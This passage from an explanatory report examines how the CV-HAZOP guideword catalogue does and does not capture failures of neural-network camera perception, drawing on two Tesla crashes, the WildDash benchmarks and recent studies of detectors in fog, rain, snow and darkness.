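# Optical hazards and learned failures in camera perception: what guideword catalogues capture

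## Background: guideword hazard analysis, visual hazards and neural networks

In camera perception, a machine turns images into a description of which objects are around it and where they are. Neural networks now do most of this work in driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Engineers fit these networks to example images instead of writing their rules by hand. Safety engineers have borrowed guideword hazard analysis from the chemical industry to list the elements and relations in a scene that make images difficult for computer vision. They call these visual hazards, and examples include glare, reflections, fog and motion blur.

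On 28 November 2023 a Tesla Model Y struck and killed a 71-year-old woman on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix in Arizona. The car was running Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires the driver to stay attentive and intervene when needed. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report, sun glare was impairing visibility there, and the woman had got out to help direct traffic after an earlier accident. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the death prompted a federal defect investigation. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set out to assess how FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had reports of nine incidents that might be tied to the problem, one of them fatal,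 according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). NHTSA wrote that the camera-based system performs significantly worse in glare and airborne obscurants. When a low sun drives part of the camera's sensor to its maximum value, a person in that part of the frame leaves little or no trace in the pixels, and later processing cannot recover the missing detail.

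In the other case, in Taiwan, a delivery truck overturned on National Highway 1 at 6:35 am on 1 June 2020 and a Tesla drove into it, according to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020). Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* reports that the driver told police he was using Autopilot, an earlier Tesla assistance system, at about 110 km/h. The truck is visible in the video, and Gizmodo's *Tesla Model 3 drives straight into overturned truck* (2020) reports that the crash happened in broad daylight and clear weather.

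The reason the car did not stop is less certain than it looks in the video. Nobody had analysed the car's data when CleanTechnica's *The Latest “My Tesla Ran Into A Really Big Truck* (2020) appeared a day later. Space Coast Daily's *Self-Driving Cars Still Cause Accidents* (2020) gave two possible explanations. One was that Tesla's system may have been able to identify the back or side of a truck but not its top. The other, suggested by the simulation company Cognata, was that the system mistook the truck for an overexposed blob of light, which would make this an optical failure after all. Cognata added that only Tesla's data could settle the matter.

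If the unfamiliar roof was to blame, the image held everything a person would need to recognise the truck, and the fault lay in what the network had learned, or failed to learn, from its training data. An analyst given a prompt such as "more light" will think of sun glare almost at once. The two cases raise the question of whether any prompt about light, air, objects or cameras would have led the same analyst to the truck before the crash. The answer determines how far anyone can rely on a list of visual hazards when testing a learned system.

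### How a HAZOP works

HAZOP stands for hazard and operability study. Mocellin (2022) writes in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* that industry adopted this and related methods on a large scale after a series of disasters in the 1970s. A team with mixed expertise first models the system and divides the model into parts, or locations. For each location, it chooses parameters, the properties that describe how that part works. It then applies a short list of guidewords to every parameter and considers what each combination could mean. For a coolant pipe with the parameter "flow", "less" means less coolant than the design calls for. The team writes down the possible causes (a half-closed valve, a leak), what would follow (the reactor overheats) and what might prevent it. "Reverse" means coolant running backwards, which the team might never have raised unprompted. Some combinations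 are meaningless, and the team skips them.

The method is strong because it requires analysts to go through every combination, but it is limited because they must still work out what each one means. A guideword only indicates a direction, and an analyst who lacks the relevant knowledge will leave the cell empty.

### CV-HAZOP

In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this procedure to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*, to their knowledge the first extensive attempt to do so. They also considered the standard methods of failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from the ways each component can fail, and fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. They preferred HAZOP because it suits systems the analyst knows little about at the start, and because its guidewords stimulate ideas in a way the other methods do not.

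Their model follows information through five elements. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or water, meets one or more objects and reaches an observer, the camera, which turns it into digital data. An algorithm then extracts a result from the data. In this model, a hazard is anything that causes a loss of information along the way. The five elements became seven locations because the group split the observer into optomechanics and electronics, and added a separate location called "Objects" for effects that arise between several objects, such as one hiding another.

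Each location has its own parameters, 52 in all. Those of the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. Seven of the 17 guidewords are used in every HAZOP ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than"). The group added five for space, such as "where else" and "in front of / behind", and five for time, such as "faster / slower". Multiplying 52 by 17 gives 884 combinations. Nine experts spent a year on them, according to a summary that Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger wrote for the magazine *ERCIM News*. At least three of the paper's authors covered each location, and the contributors then compared and discussed their findings. Some combinations yielded nothing (the spatial words "close" and "remote" make no sense for the camera's electronics) and others yielded several meanings. The final list has 947 entries.

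A later version online, the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, has 1,470 numbered rows. That figure overstates the number of separate hazards. Some rows hold only the word "MISSING" or a reference to another row, and a single meaning often takes up several rows, one for each consequence or risk. Three of its entries, in slightly simplified wording, show the form:

| Entry | Location | Guideword | Parameter | Meaning | Risk |
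|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Light sources | In front of | Position | The light source is part of the scene, in front of the camera | Overexposure of parts of the image |
| 346 | Object | More | Orientation | The object has a more unusual orientation than expected | Incorrect recognition of the object |
| 1,378 | Algorithm | Before | Models | Training stopped too early and covered only some relevant situations | Misreading of situations outside the training |

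Entry 45 describes the Arizona sun well enough for an engineer to test it by pointing the camera at a low sun with a person in front of it and checking the output. Entry 346 also fits the overturned truck in wording, but what counts as unusual for a learned system depends on its training images, which the entry does not describe. The analyst therefore has to think of a truck on its side unaided. Other entries do concern training, including 1,378, 1,353 (the trained model covers too few variants of a task) and 1,355 (good cases trained as bad and the reverse). Some optical entries also involve learning. In entries 198 and 199, a medium skews colours and detection fails because the training data came from unfiltered light. The people who compiled the list clearly knew that vision systems learn, but these entries do not indicate which situations a particular network has missed.

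Zendel and colleagues intended the list mainly for evaluating test data. An evaluator strikes out the entries that do not apply to the task and marks which of the rest occur in a set of test images. The share of remaining entries that occur measures the set's coverage, and each missing entry informally specifies a new test case.

They first tried it on stereo matching, which estimates depth from two cameras side by side. The algorithm looks for the same point in the left and right images. The sideways offset between the two positions, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects. At that time, engineers mostly designed such algorithms by hand. One of the six algorithms the group tested compares a small window of pixels in one image with candidate windows in the other and picks the one with the smallest sum of brightness differences. The weak point of such a rule is easy to derive, since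 all windows on a blank wall look alike. The list includes an entry for an object with no texture, with the risk that the algorithm finds no reliable match.

Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to stereo matching and 552 inapplicable; they could not decide the other 106 from existing test data alone. They then outlined hazards in the images of three public datasets and counted pixels whose disparity was wrong by more than two pixels. Across the six algorithms and three datasets, the error rate inside the outlined areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for whole images. Boxes of similar size at random positions gave about the same error as whole images, so the hazards seem to account for most of the difference. The results for KITTI, the one dataset of road scenes, are less reliable, because reference measurements existed for only about 37 per cent of the pixels in the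 outlined areas. Still, the experiment supports using the list as a guide to what causes errors in hand-designed stereo algorithms. None of the six algorithms had learned from labelled images, so the experiment does not show how well the list works for systems that do.

### What a learned system does with an image

A neural network for images is a long sequence of simple calculations with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The two main designs are the convolutional network and the vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often three pixels by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the grid at each position. Its early layers respond to edges and spots of colour, and its later layers combine those responses over larger areas. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, converts each patch into a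 list of numbers, and updates each list with information from all the other patches, in proportions it computes from the image.

Engineers set the weights by training. They collect images that people have labelled, run them through the network, and compute a penalty for each. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the usual penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0. An optimisation procedure called gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody specifies how to recognise a truck. An engineer can find the weak point of the stereo rule above from its design, but a trained network has only its weights to inspect, and its weak points depend on the training images.

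The labels form a fixed set, which the engineers choose before training. For each label k the last layer of the network produces a score zₖ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all labels, so the probabilities always add up to 1. If a network scores the labels car, truck and pedestrian at 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If every score were ten lower, as might happen if the image resembled none of the three, the probabilities would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The network must still divide a total of 1 among car, truck and pedestrian when it is shown a cow. A network's confidence is the probability it assigns to its output. Softmax alone does not guarantee that a network is calibrated, meaning that outputs with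 a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and likewise at every other level.

Driving needs more than classification, the task discussed so far, which assigns one label to a whole image. In object detection, the network outputs a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence, and the system normally discards boxes below some threshold. Errors include a wrong label, a badly placed box, a box around nothing or, as might happen with the overturned truck, no box at all. In semantic segmentation, the network labels every pixel as road, pavement, vehicle and so on. Unless the engineers have provided a label for "other", the pixels of an object outside the label set take on one of the known labels, possibly "road". The same gap in training can therefore lead to a missed object in detection and a wrong label in segmentation.

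Engineers assume that the training images and their labels are random draws from one distribution, the training distribution, and they estimate how good the network is from further draws kept out of training. The estimate holds for new images from the same distribution but does not extend to images from a different one, which are common on the road. This difference is called distribution shift. In covariate shift, the appearance of the images changes, as when a network trained on summer roads is used in snow. In semantic shift, new kinds of object appear, as when the network with three labels is shown a cow.

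An overturned truck is the same kind of case as the snow, since "truck" is among the labels and only the view is unusual. But if training images contain almost no trucks lying across a motorway, test images from the same distribution will contain almost none either, so a network could miss every one of them and still score very well.

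## Whether a hazard must be a loss of image information

Zendel and colleagues define hazards as all circumstances and relations that "cause a loss of information". The Arizona sun plainly fits this definition. If the car in Taiwan had a clear image of the truck but its network failed to recognise it, that crash fits only if "information" is read loosely, to include what a system infers from an image as well as what the image contains.

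### The information-flow model

Zendel and colleagues use "information" for data that someone has given a meaning, and set aside the word's mathematical sense. Their model starts with all the data about the scene and all the interpretations needed to solve the task. The light, the camera and the algorithm can then only reduce or distort this information, and even rounding errors in the algorithm remove some of it.

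The group built this model from three bodies of theory. They took the outline from information theory, in which a transmitter sends a message to a receiver and noise enters on the way.

A camera measures a continuous signal at separate points, so by the sampling theorem it can represent a regular change faithfully only if it takes more than two samples per cycle. A lamp that pulses 50 times a second seems to pulse 10 times a second when filmed at 30 frames a second. Fine stripes can produce false coarse patterns in the same way. In entry 458 of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, such a pattern makes a stereo algorithm match the wrong pieces of texture and compute wrong depths.

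The rendering equation comes from computer graphics, where programmers use it to work out what a virtual camera would record:

L(x, ω) = E(x, ω) + ∫ r(x, ω′, ω) L′(x, ω′) cos θ′ dω′

L is the light that leaves point x on a surface in direction ω, and E is the part the surface emits itself. The integral adds up the light L′ arriving from every direction ω′. It weights that light by r, which describes how strongly the surface reflects light from ω′ towards ω, and by the cosine of the angle θ′ between ω′ and the perpendicular to the surface. The terms match the catalogue's locations fairly well. E belongs to the light sources and r to the object. L′ has often bounced off another surface first, and this repeated bouncing led the group to add the location "Objects".

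None of the three theories is about learning. In information theory, the receiver normally knows the code before the message arrives, whereas a network has to learn it from labelled examples. In the model, the right interpretation is assumed to exist at the start, and the flow has no separate training step.

Zendel and colleagues also assign each hazard to the location where it first occurs, even though its effect appears only in the algorithm's output. This keeps the search manageable. It also means an overturned truck counts as a hazard of the object, because the unusual orientation comes first, even if a network trained on a few hundred overturned trucks would have detected it.

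### Lost and misused information

A stricter definition separates the two crashes. Information is lost when two scenes that require different answers produce the same image. Suppose glare drives a patch of the sensor to its maximum value whether or not a person is standing there. A network that works from that image alone gives the same output for both scenes, so it must be wrong about one of them. Training can't fix this, although a well-calibrated network could report low confidence. Information is misused when the network gets the answer wrong even though the image contains enough information to determine it, so another network, or the same one trained on other images, could get it right.

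Information theory's measure of information does not capture misuse very well. Entry 1,355 covers training in which good cases were labelled bad and bad ones good. Suppose half of all images show a danger and a network trained this way misclassifies every image. Its output still carries one full bit about each image, the most possible here, because anyone who knew about the swap could recover the right answer. But the car would brake for clear roads and drive into obstacles. Zendel and colleagues tie information to meaning, so they can count this as a loss. Their definition therefore covers learned failures, but it is so broad that "loss of information" means little more than "wrong output" and no longer helps an analyst work out where to look.

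A tester also needs a way to tell whether an image still contains enough information to determine the answer. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argue in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change to an image should not affect a machine's decision if it does not affect a person's. They showed about 2,000 participants pictures altered in eight ways, such as blur, frost and noise, and asked them to recognise cars. They set an alteration's strength at 0 if people could not see it or if it improved the picture. Otherwise, they set it at 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) measures how well the altered picture preserves the original and 1 means perfect quality. The participants' results gave a limit of 0.84 for frost, so a network's accuracy should not fall for any frost up to that strength.

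ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, failed on images with altered contrast, defocus blur and added noise, although people have no problem recognising a car in them, according to Hu and colleagues. The images had lost some information but kept enough to identify the car. Optical damage and misuse of the remaining information can therefore occur in the same image, and the line between them depends on how much information the task needs.

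People's ability to recognise the car shows that the information is in the image, but their failure to do so does not show that it is lost, because it may remain in a form that only a machine can use. The method also needs an original picture to compare with the altered one. A picture of a truck on its side in clear daylight has no unaltered original, so the strength of alteration is undefined.

### The argument against coverage

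The case that a catalogue like CV-HAZOP cannot cover learned failures has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The entries describe deviations in a scene or a sensor.
2. Whether a network errs depends on how the image relates to its training data.
3. Two networks can differ on the same image.
4. Therefore no list of image properties alone can fix which images a network will fail on.

Let F(x, w) be 1 if a network with weights w is wrong about image x, and 0 if it is right. A list of image properties describes only x, but networks can differ on the same image. When F is 1 for one set of weights and 0 for another, no description of x, however detailed, can determine F. The exception is lost information, because then every network will be wrong about at least one of the scenes that could have produced the image.

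Most entries describe a scene or a sensor. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, 1,277 of the 1,470 rows concern light, the medium, objects or the camera, and the other 193 concern the algorithm. But many of the scene entries describe a deviation from what someone expected, and a few tie that expectation to training. In entry 30, a light source has moved, which lowers the detection rate of an algorithm trained on old scene data. Such entries go beyond properties of the image because they relate a scene to a training set, but the analyst has to supply the training set.

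Failures do depend on training data, but this dependence is easy to overstate. Sun and Lampert (2019) point out in *KS(conf)* that the quality of a classifier's predictions cannot be guaranteed on data from a distribution other than the one it was trained on. The classifier may still be right about such data, and networks also fail on images from their own training distribution. Because training usually starts from random weights, two networks trained on identical images can disagree about a new one, so the image and the training data together do not determine whether a network will fail.

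A hazard catalogue can be useful even though systems perform differently on the same image, as hand-designed algorithms already did. The hazards that Zendel and colleagues outlined raised the error rates of their six stereo algorithms by very different amounts, but all six did worse inside the outlined areas because they all need texture to find matching points.

Coverage therefore depends on how far the failures of different networks overlap. Networks may share gaps in their training data, even though they have no single matching rule in common. In *WildDash*, a later test set of road scenes, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues note that most public datasets for labelling road images lean heavily towards Western countries, particularly Central Europe. Auto rickshaws are probably rare in all of them. If so, "unfamiliar three-wheeled vehicle" would be a fair catalogue entry for any network trained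 on those datasets, much as "no texture" is for stereo. A catalogue would still not capture failures peculiar to one network.

### Naming a cause, naming an effect and prompting a test

People who disagree about coverage often want different things from an entry. One analyst wants the reason for an error, another wants to know what the output will look like, and a tester wants to know what to put in front of the camera. Four entries from the checklist show how far apart these can be:

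| Entry | Cause | Effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, light source in front of the camera | Direct light reaches the sensor | Overexposed parts of the image | Point the camera at a low sun |
| 346, object in an unusual orientation | Not given for a learned system | Incorrect recognition | Analyst must choose the object and the angle |
| 1,365, wrong labels in the training data | Label errors | Erroneous or ambiguous results | Check the labels; no particular image follows |
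| 1,374, one-off event taken as typical | A model built around an exception | Misclassification | None until someone identifies the event |

The glare entry does well on all three counts. For learned failures, no object or algorithm entry gives both a cause and an image to test. The object entries suggest tests and the algorithm entries give causes, so an analyst who wants both has to connect them.

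### What the algorithm entries cover

The catalogue does have a location for the algorithm, which is the obvious objection to the argument. That location has 193 rows under six parameters, and many describe ordinary software problems. The rows for the runtime environment (29), real-time performance (17) and the algorithm's settings (20) include late results, confused units and a process assigned to the wrong processor. Another 37 rows deal with the use of earlier frames, and 38 cover calibration, meaning the measurement of a camera's geometry rather than the calibration of a network's confidence.

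That leaves 52 rows on "models", the algorithm's stored knowledge of what it is looking for. About ten of these mention training or learning outright. Several describe faults that anyone who works with neural networks will recognise:

- In 1,341 the system has learned everything as normal, so it detects no critical scenes.
- In 1,344 an over-specific model confuses noise with signal, which machine-learning engineers call overfitting.
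- In 1,363 wrong probabilities lead to incorrect confidences.
- In 1,380 the system goes on learning in operation and comes to treat a critical situation as normal because it keeps recurring.

So the catalogue covers more than scenes and sensors, but none of the 52 rows clearly describes a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails under other conditions. A network can learn a shortcut even when images are plentiful, labels are correct and training runs for the right length of time. Entry 1,356, "inadequate model assumptions", could include shortcuts, but only because it is broad enough to include almost anything.

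People who turn the checklist into image tests also tend to drop the algorithm rows. Hu and colleagues removed all of them because they change the algorithm, not the image. They also removed the entries on time and on the number of observers, and kept 954. For *WildDash*, Zendel and colleagues grouped the relevant hazards into ten clusters. Nine concern blur, lens distortion, underexposure, overexposure, particles, the windscreen, the car's own bonnet, or things that cover or hide the road and objects. The tenth, "variations", includes uncommon examples of known classes. No cluster covers faults in training, which makes sense because a test image cannot show that training was stopped too early.

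### Odd objects and what counts as expected

The object entries in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* support a better reply. "Other than" applied to position gives an object out of place for its surroundings (283), and "where else" gives one in a "forbidden" location, which causes the whole scene to be misinterpreted (286). "Other than" applied to texture gives an object with a completely different surface from the expected one, which the algorithm may confuse with something else (455). Entry 452 covers a texture that resembles the outline of another object. A bus with a life-size cyclist printed on its side would be an example. The light, air and camera may be perfect in all these cases, so an analyst can use guidewords to find hazards that don't involve an optical fault.

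What the entries lead to depends on who reads them. "Other than" applied to an object's shape yields entries 383 and 384, which list the risks of wrong depth in stereo and wrong estimates of movement. An analyst who worked on object detection would probably have written that the system misses the object. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* that analysts can read the same generic entry in considerably different ways. They now have the analysts agree on one summary per entry and write down as precisely as possible what a test image must contain. They also suggest that the affected area should be large enough to matter, for instance 1/64 of the image. Entry 346 might become "a lorry lying on its side across the lane, filling at least 1/64 of the frame", which is an excellent test, though the analyst has to think of the lorry.

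The word "expected" poses a deeper difficulty. The design of a chemical plant specifies how much coolant should flow, but nobody specifies how a truck should look. A learned system's closest equivalent to a statement of intent is its training data, so an analyst would have to tally the angles from which the training images show trucks before "more unusual than expected" had a definite meaning.

### Scenes described in words and patterns in pixels

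Even a careful count of trucks may use the wrong categories. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) argue this in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, as part of a list of safety concerns drawn up at the car-parts supplier Bosch. People analyse a difficult scene semantically, in terms of lighting, the type and position of objects and what the people in it are doing. A network learns correlations in the data, such as those between pixel values and the boxes around objects. Its errors depend on the distribution of pixel values, which has far too many dimensions for anyone to picture. People can only approach that distribution indirectly, through factors such as weather or daylight, and they may leave out something that affects the network's errors. Willers and colleagues conclude that it is hardly possible to tell in advance which rare situations will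 be critical for a network, and so it is very hard to define the right test cases.

I<br>

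## How much optical hazards degrade neural networks

The checklist was a fair guide to where hand-designed stereo algorithms fail. Testing whether it also works for neural networks requires road images labelled with their hazards. Zendel and colleagues built two such datasets, WildDash in 2018 and WildDash 2 in 2022. Zendel's doctoral thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), reprints the papers on both.

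### WildDash and its ten hazard groups

The ten WildDash clusters are coarser than the checklist because the group could not find enough images to test every entry separately, and it is often unclear from an image which entry it belongs to. For example, a car may look blurred because it was moving or because the lens was out of focus.

Six clusters are clearly optical, including particles in the air (fog, rain, snow) and the windscreen (smudges, raindrops, reflections). Occlusion and the car's own bonnet are optical in the wider sense that something blocks the line of sight. "Coverage" is harder to classify because it includes anything that covers the road or changes its appearance, and the camera may still have a clear view of that surface. "Variations" is not optical, since it covers unusual vehicles and clothing.

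The images are frames from dashcam videos on YouTube. For each frame, the group rated every hazard as "none", "low" or "high", where "high" means the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or the appearance of people or vehicles. The benchmark has 141 road scenes, plus 15 images from outside the task, such as one of an aquarium.

They scored semantic segmentation by intersection over union (IoU). For the label "road", this is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators call road, divided by the number that at least one of them calls road. The mean over all labels is the mIoU. If none, low and high stand for the mIoU on the images with each severity of a hazard, the drop is

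1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low)

For overexposure, the three scores were 32.2, 23.5 and 17.0 per cent, a drop of 47 per cent from first to last (1 − 17.0/32.2). The 2018 paper prints the formula with "none" and "high" swapped, but its figures match the version used here. The convolutional network was trained on 18,000 images from Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide dataset of street scenes.

These early figures are rough. Splitting 141 images by severity leaves small groups, and the formula can never give a negative result, because it compares the worse of two scores with the better of two. Images with heavy road coverage scored higher than images with none, 32.8 against 31.0, but the formula still gave a drop of 8 per cent for coverage.

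### WildDash 2 and the cost of each hazard

WildDash 2 has 5,032 frames, 776 of them in the hidden benchmark. The task is panoptic segmentation, which is semantic segmentation that also separates individual cars and people. A predicted segment matches a true one if they have the same label and their IoU exceeds 0.5. The panoptic quality (PQ) is then

PQ = (sum of IoU over all matches) / (TP + ½ FP + ½ FN)

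TP is the number of matches, FP is the number of predicted segments without a match, and FN is the number of true segments the network missed. If a scene has two cars and the network finds one with an IoU of 0.8 and misses the other, its PQ for cars is 0.8/1.5, or 0.53.

Zendel and colleagues tested two versions of one network. They trained the first on Mapillary Vistas alone, then made the second by training the first further on 3,618 WildDash 2 frames and an equal number of Mapillary images. For each hazard, they used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks images by score and checks whether those with the hazard rank lower or higher than expected by chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the hazard had no effect.

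| Hazard group | Drop in mIoU, 2018 | Drop in PQ, 2022, Mapillary only (p) | Drop in PQ, 2022, WildDash 2 added (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road coverage | 8% | 46.6% (0.0002) | 21.0% (0.0008) |
| Particles | 3% | 30.0% (0.0007) | 14.8% (0.0595) |
| Windscreen | 12% | 28.7% (0.0015) | 26.3% (0.0028) |
| Underexposure | 34% | 28.4% (0.0003) | 11.0% (0.0057) |
| Blur | 17% | 22.6% (0.0028) | 15.5% (0.0588) |
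| Overexposure | 47% | 15.7% (0.0060) | 6.7% (0.0595) |
| Variations | 9% | 12.3% (0.1502) | 6.1% (0.1115) |
| Own bonnet | 32% | 8.8% (0.0694) | 6.3% (0.0191) |
| Occlusion | 5% | 3.3% (0.0202) | 2.6% (0.1165) |
| Lens distortion | 15% | 0.0% (0.0967) | 0.0% (0.0914) |

For the network trained on Mapillary alone, seven of the ten hazard groups are significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If no hazard had any effect, ten tests at that threshold would still produce 0.5 false positives on average, so a stricter analysis would divide the threshold by ten, to 0.5 per cent. Road coverage, particles, windscreen, underexposure and blur still pass, and overexposure narrowly misses. This is good evidence that the optical part of the catalogue identifies images on which a learned system does worse.

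The evidence is weaker on how much each hazard degrades performance. The ranking of hazards by performance drop changed almost completely between 2018 and 2022, though the networks, tasks and images also changed. Hazards also tend to occur together (a wet windscreen usually means a wet road), so the drop measured for one group of hazards may include part of another's.

Road coverage caused the largest performance drop of any hazard group in 2022, although the camera images may still have contained all the necessary information. The extra training cut that drop by more than half and had a similar effect for particles and darkness. The drop for windscreen hazards barely changed, even though more than a third of WildDash 2 frames show them to some degree. This may be because smudges and raindrops hide what lies behind them.

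The benchmark provides the least evidence on variations, the only group that is not optical. Only about 0.5 per cent of the frames, some 25 images, show a strongly unusual vehicle or person. The estimated drop of 12.3 per cent is not far below the drop for overexposure, but with so few cases it could be due to chance.

### Image damage that people tolerate

The WildDash frames have no undamaged originals, so we can't tell how a network would have performed on the same street without the hazard. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by altering images. They took 50 alterations from two existing software collections and looked for checklist entries that each could reproduce. Defocus blur, for instance, corresponds to entry 1,018, which concerns the camera's focus. They judged 45 of the 50 to be safety-related and tested eight.

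Hu and colleagues' participants saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds before deciding whether it showed a car. The limits therefore describe what people can recognise at a glance, and they could probably have tolerated more damage to the image with a longer look. The first requirement was that the network's accuracy not fall when the change to the image stayed within those limits. The second compared the network's answers before and after the change, whether or not they were correct.

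None of the 13 networks met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Passing required evidence of no loss in accuracy, so a network with no real loss could fail because there was too little data. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50 fell from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent, a gap of 0.45 percentage points, which is smaller than its standard deviation of 0.61. Altered contrast caused larger drops on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures, where accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 8.0 points depending on the network.

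Accuracy lost within the limits counts as misuse of information. Hu and colleagues were not surprised by such losses, since nobody had trained the networks on images covering the range that people tolerate. Although a guideword about the camera led to the test, the losses were at least partly due to a gap in training.

### Current networks in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Object detectors trained only on clear daytime images can lose much of their accuracy in bad conditions. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 such images from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night. They measured accuracy with mAP50, which combines the share of a detector's boxes that are right with the share of objects it finds, averaged over the classes.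 A box counts as right if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. Compared with clear BDD100K images, mAP50 fell by at most 3 per cent in fog, 16 to 24 per cent in snow, 19 to 35 per cent in rain and 50 to 63 per cent at night.

The night figure overstates the loss for most objects because the average weights all four classes equally, although the night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. The detectors lost 73 to 91 per cent of their score on trucks and 77 to 88 per cent on buses, but 22 to 34 per cent on cars. They lost 35 to 49 per cent on people, which is still serious for a driving system.

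The result for fog does not show that fog is harmless either. The clear and foggy images came from different datasets, with different streets and cameras, and easier scenes in ACDC could have masked the damage. *Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2026) used SeeThroughFog, a dataset with both kinds of weather. On camera images of moderate difficulty, a detector built on a plain vision transformer scored 60.6 in clear weather, 62.3 in light fog and 54.0 in dense fog. Light fog did no visible harm, while dense fog lowered the score by about 11 per cent.

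A drop in accuracy is less dangerous if the network's confidence falls with it. Mahin and colleagues measured the average gap between the confidence of a detector's boxes and the share of those boxes that were correct. This gap stayed below 0.03 in every condition for the three YOLO detectors. For DETR, a transformer-based detector, it was 0.44 in clear weather and reached 0.58 at night. But the measure covers only the boxes a detector produces, so it leaves out any pedestrian the detector missed.

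Vision foundation models, which are trained on very large and varied image collections before being adapted to particular tasks, have not eliminated the problem. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, reached 34.3 per cent mAP on a foggy version of the Cityscapes street scenes without any training for the task. That score is respectable, but without the model's score on the clear images, it doesn't show how much the fog reduced accuracy. *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026) reports substantial losses in bad weather for vision-language models asked to outline the object that a question refers to.

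This recent evidence does not measure the effect of glare separately. ACDC has no glare category, and the training and test images described in *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (2026) include low sun only as one of several kinds of damage. The overexposure rows of the two WildDash benchmarks are still the best per-hazard numbers for glare, the hazard in the Arizona crash.

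### Whether more data and larger models have helped

Training on more varied images has clearly reduced the damage. In the 2018 WildDash experiments, a network trained on Cityscapes, about 3,000 images from Central European cities, scored 63.8 per cent on new Cityscapes images and 15.4 per cent on WildDash. The same network design scored 27.4 per cent on WildDash when trained on a similar number of Mapillary images, and 29.8 per cent when trained on about six times as many, so variety helped far more than quantity. Some of the gain from variety surely came from training on streets outside Central Europe rather than on bad weather.

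Synthetic rain allows a cleaner comparison. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) added synthetic rain and wet surfaces to Cityscapes images and retrained segmentation networks on a mixture of wet and dry scenes. The networks then did better on real rain images from ACDC and lost little performance in clear weather. Most of the largest gains were on ground labels such as road and pavement. This fits the WildDash 2 result for road coverage. Much of the harm from rain may come from changes in how the road looks, and less from drops in the air.

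Pretraining, the general training a network gets before engineers adapt it to a task, also affects how much it degrades. Montello and colleagues found that a detector lost only about 5 per cent in dense fog, instead of 11, when they started from MultiMAE, a vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images together with their depth and label maps. They also pretrained their own version on 2.82 million images from driving datasets, favouring collections with fog and heavy rain. In dense fog it beat MultiMAE by roughly one point on camera images, a margin partly within the variation between repeated runs. *ICM* (2026) likewise reports that switching to DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, gave a significantly stronger starting point for adapting from Cityscapes to ACDC.

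There is much less evidence that size alone helps. Mahin and colleagues tested two YOLOv8 detectors, a medium one that scored 0.67 in clear weather and a small one that scored 0.60. In bad conditions they kept 75 and 73 per cent of those scores, so the larger model was better throughout but not much more robust. *Bridging the Generalization Gap* tested more than 45 configurations and found no sign that higher capacity led to better test results, although with 513 training scenes and 38 test scenes it could easily have missed a benefit. The scores from 2018, 2022 and 2026 use different images and measures, so they can't be combined to show a trend.

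### Two explanations for the same drop

A foggy image has less contrast than a clear one and looks unlike anything in a clear-weather training set. Either difference could cause a network's accuracy to drop in fog, and the score alone does not show which did. Matched pictures of one scene in clear and bad weather, such as those in the WeatherProof dataset described in *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026), remove differences of place and camera but do not separate the two explanations, because fog still changes both contrast and similarity to the training set.

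In night images, accuracy can drop both because information is lost and because the network fails to use what remains. In *LiDSeg* (2026), a network trained on all of ACDC's conditions beat networks trained on a single condition by up to 12.0 mIoU points on night scenes. The single-condition networks had therefore left usable information in the dark images. *LiDSeg* also notes that night scenes contain little recoverable fine detail, which suggests that some information is lost as well. If retraining on the hazard restores accuracy, the information was in the images, but if accuracy stays low, the detail may be gone or the training may have been inadequate.

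## Reliance on texture and other shortcuts

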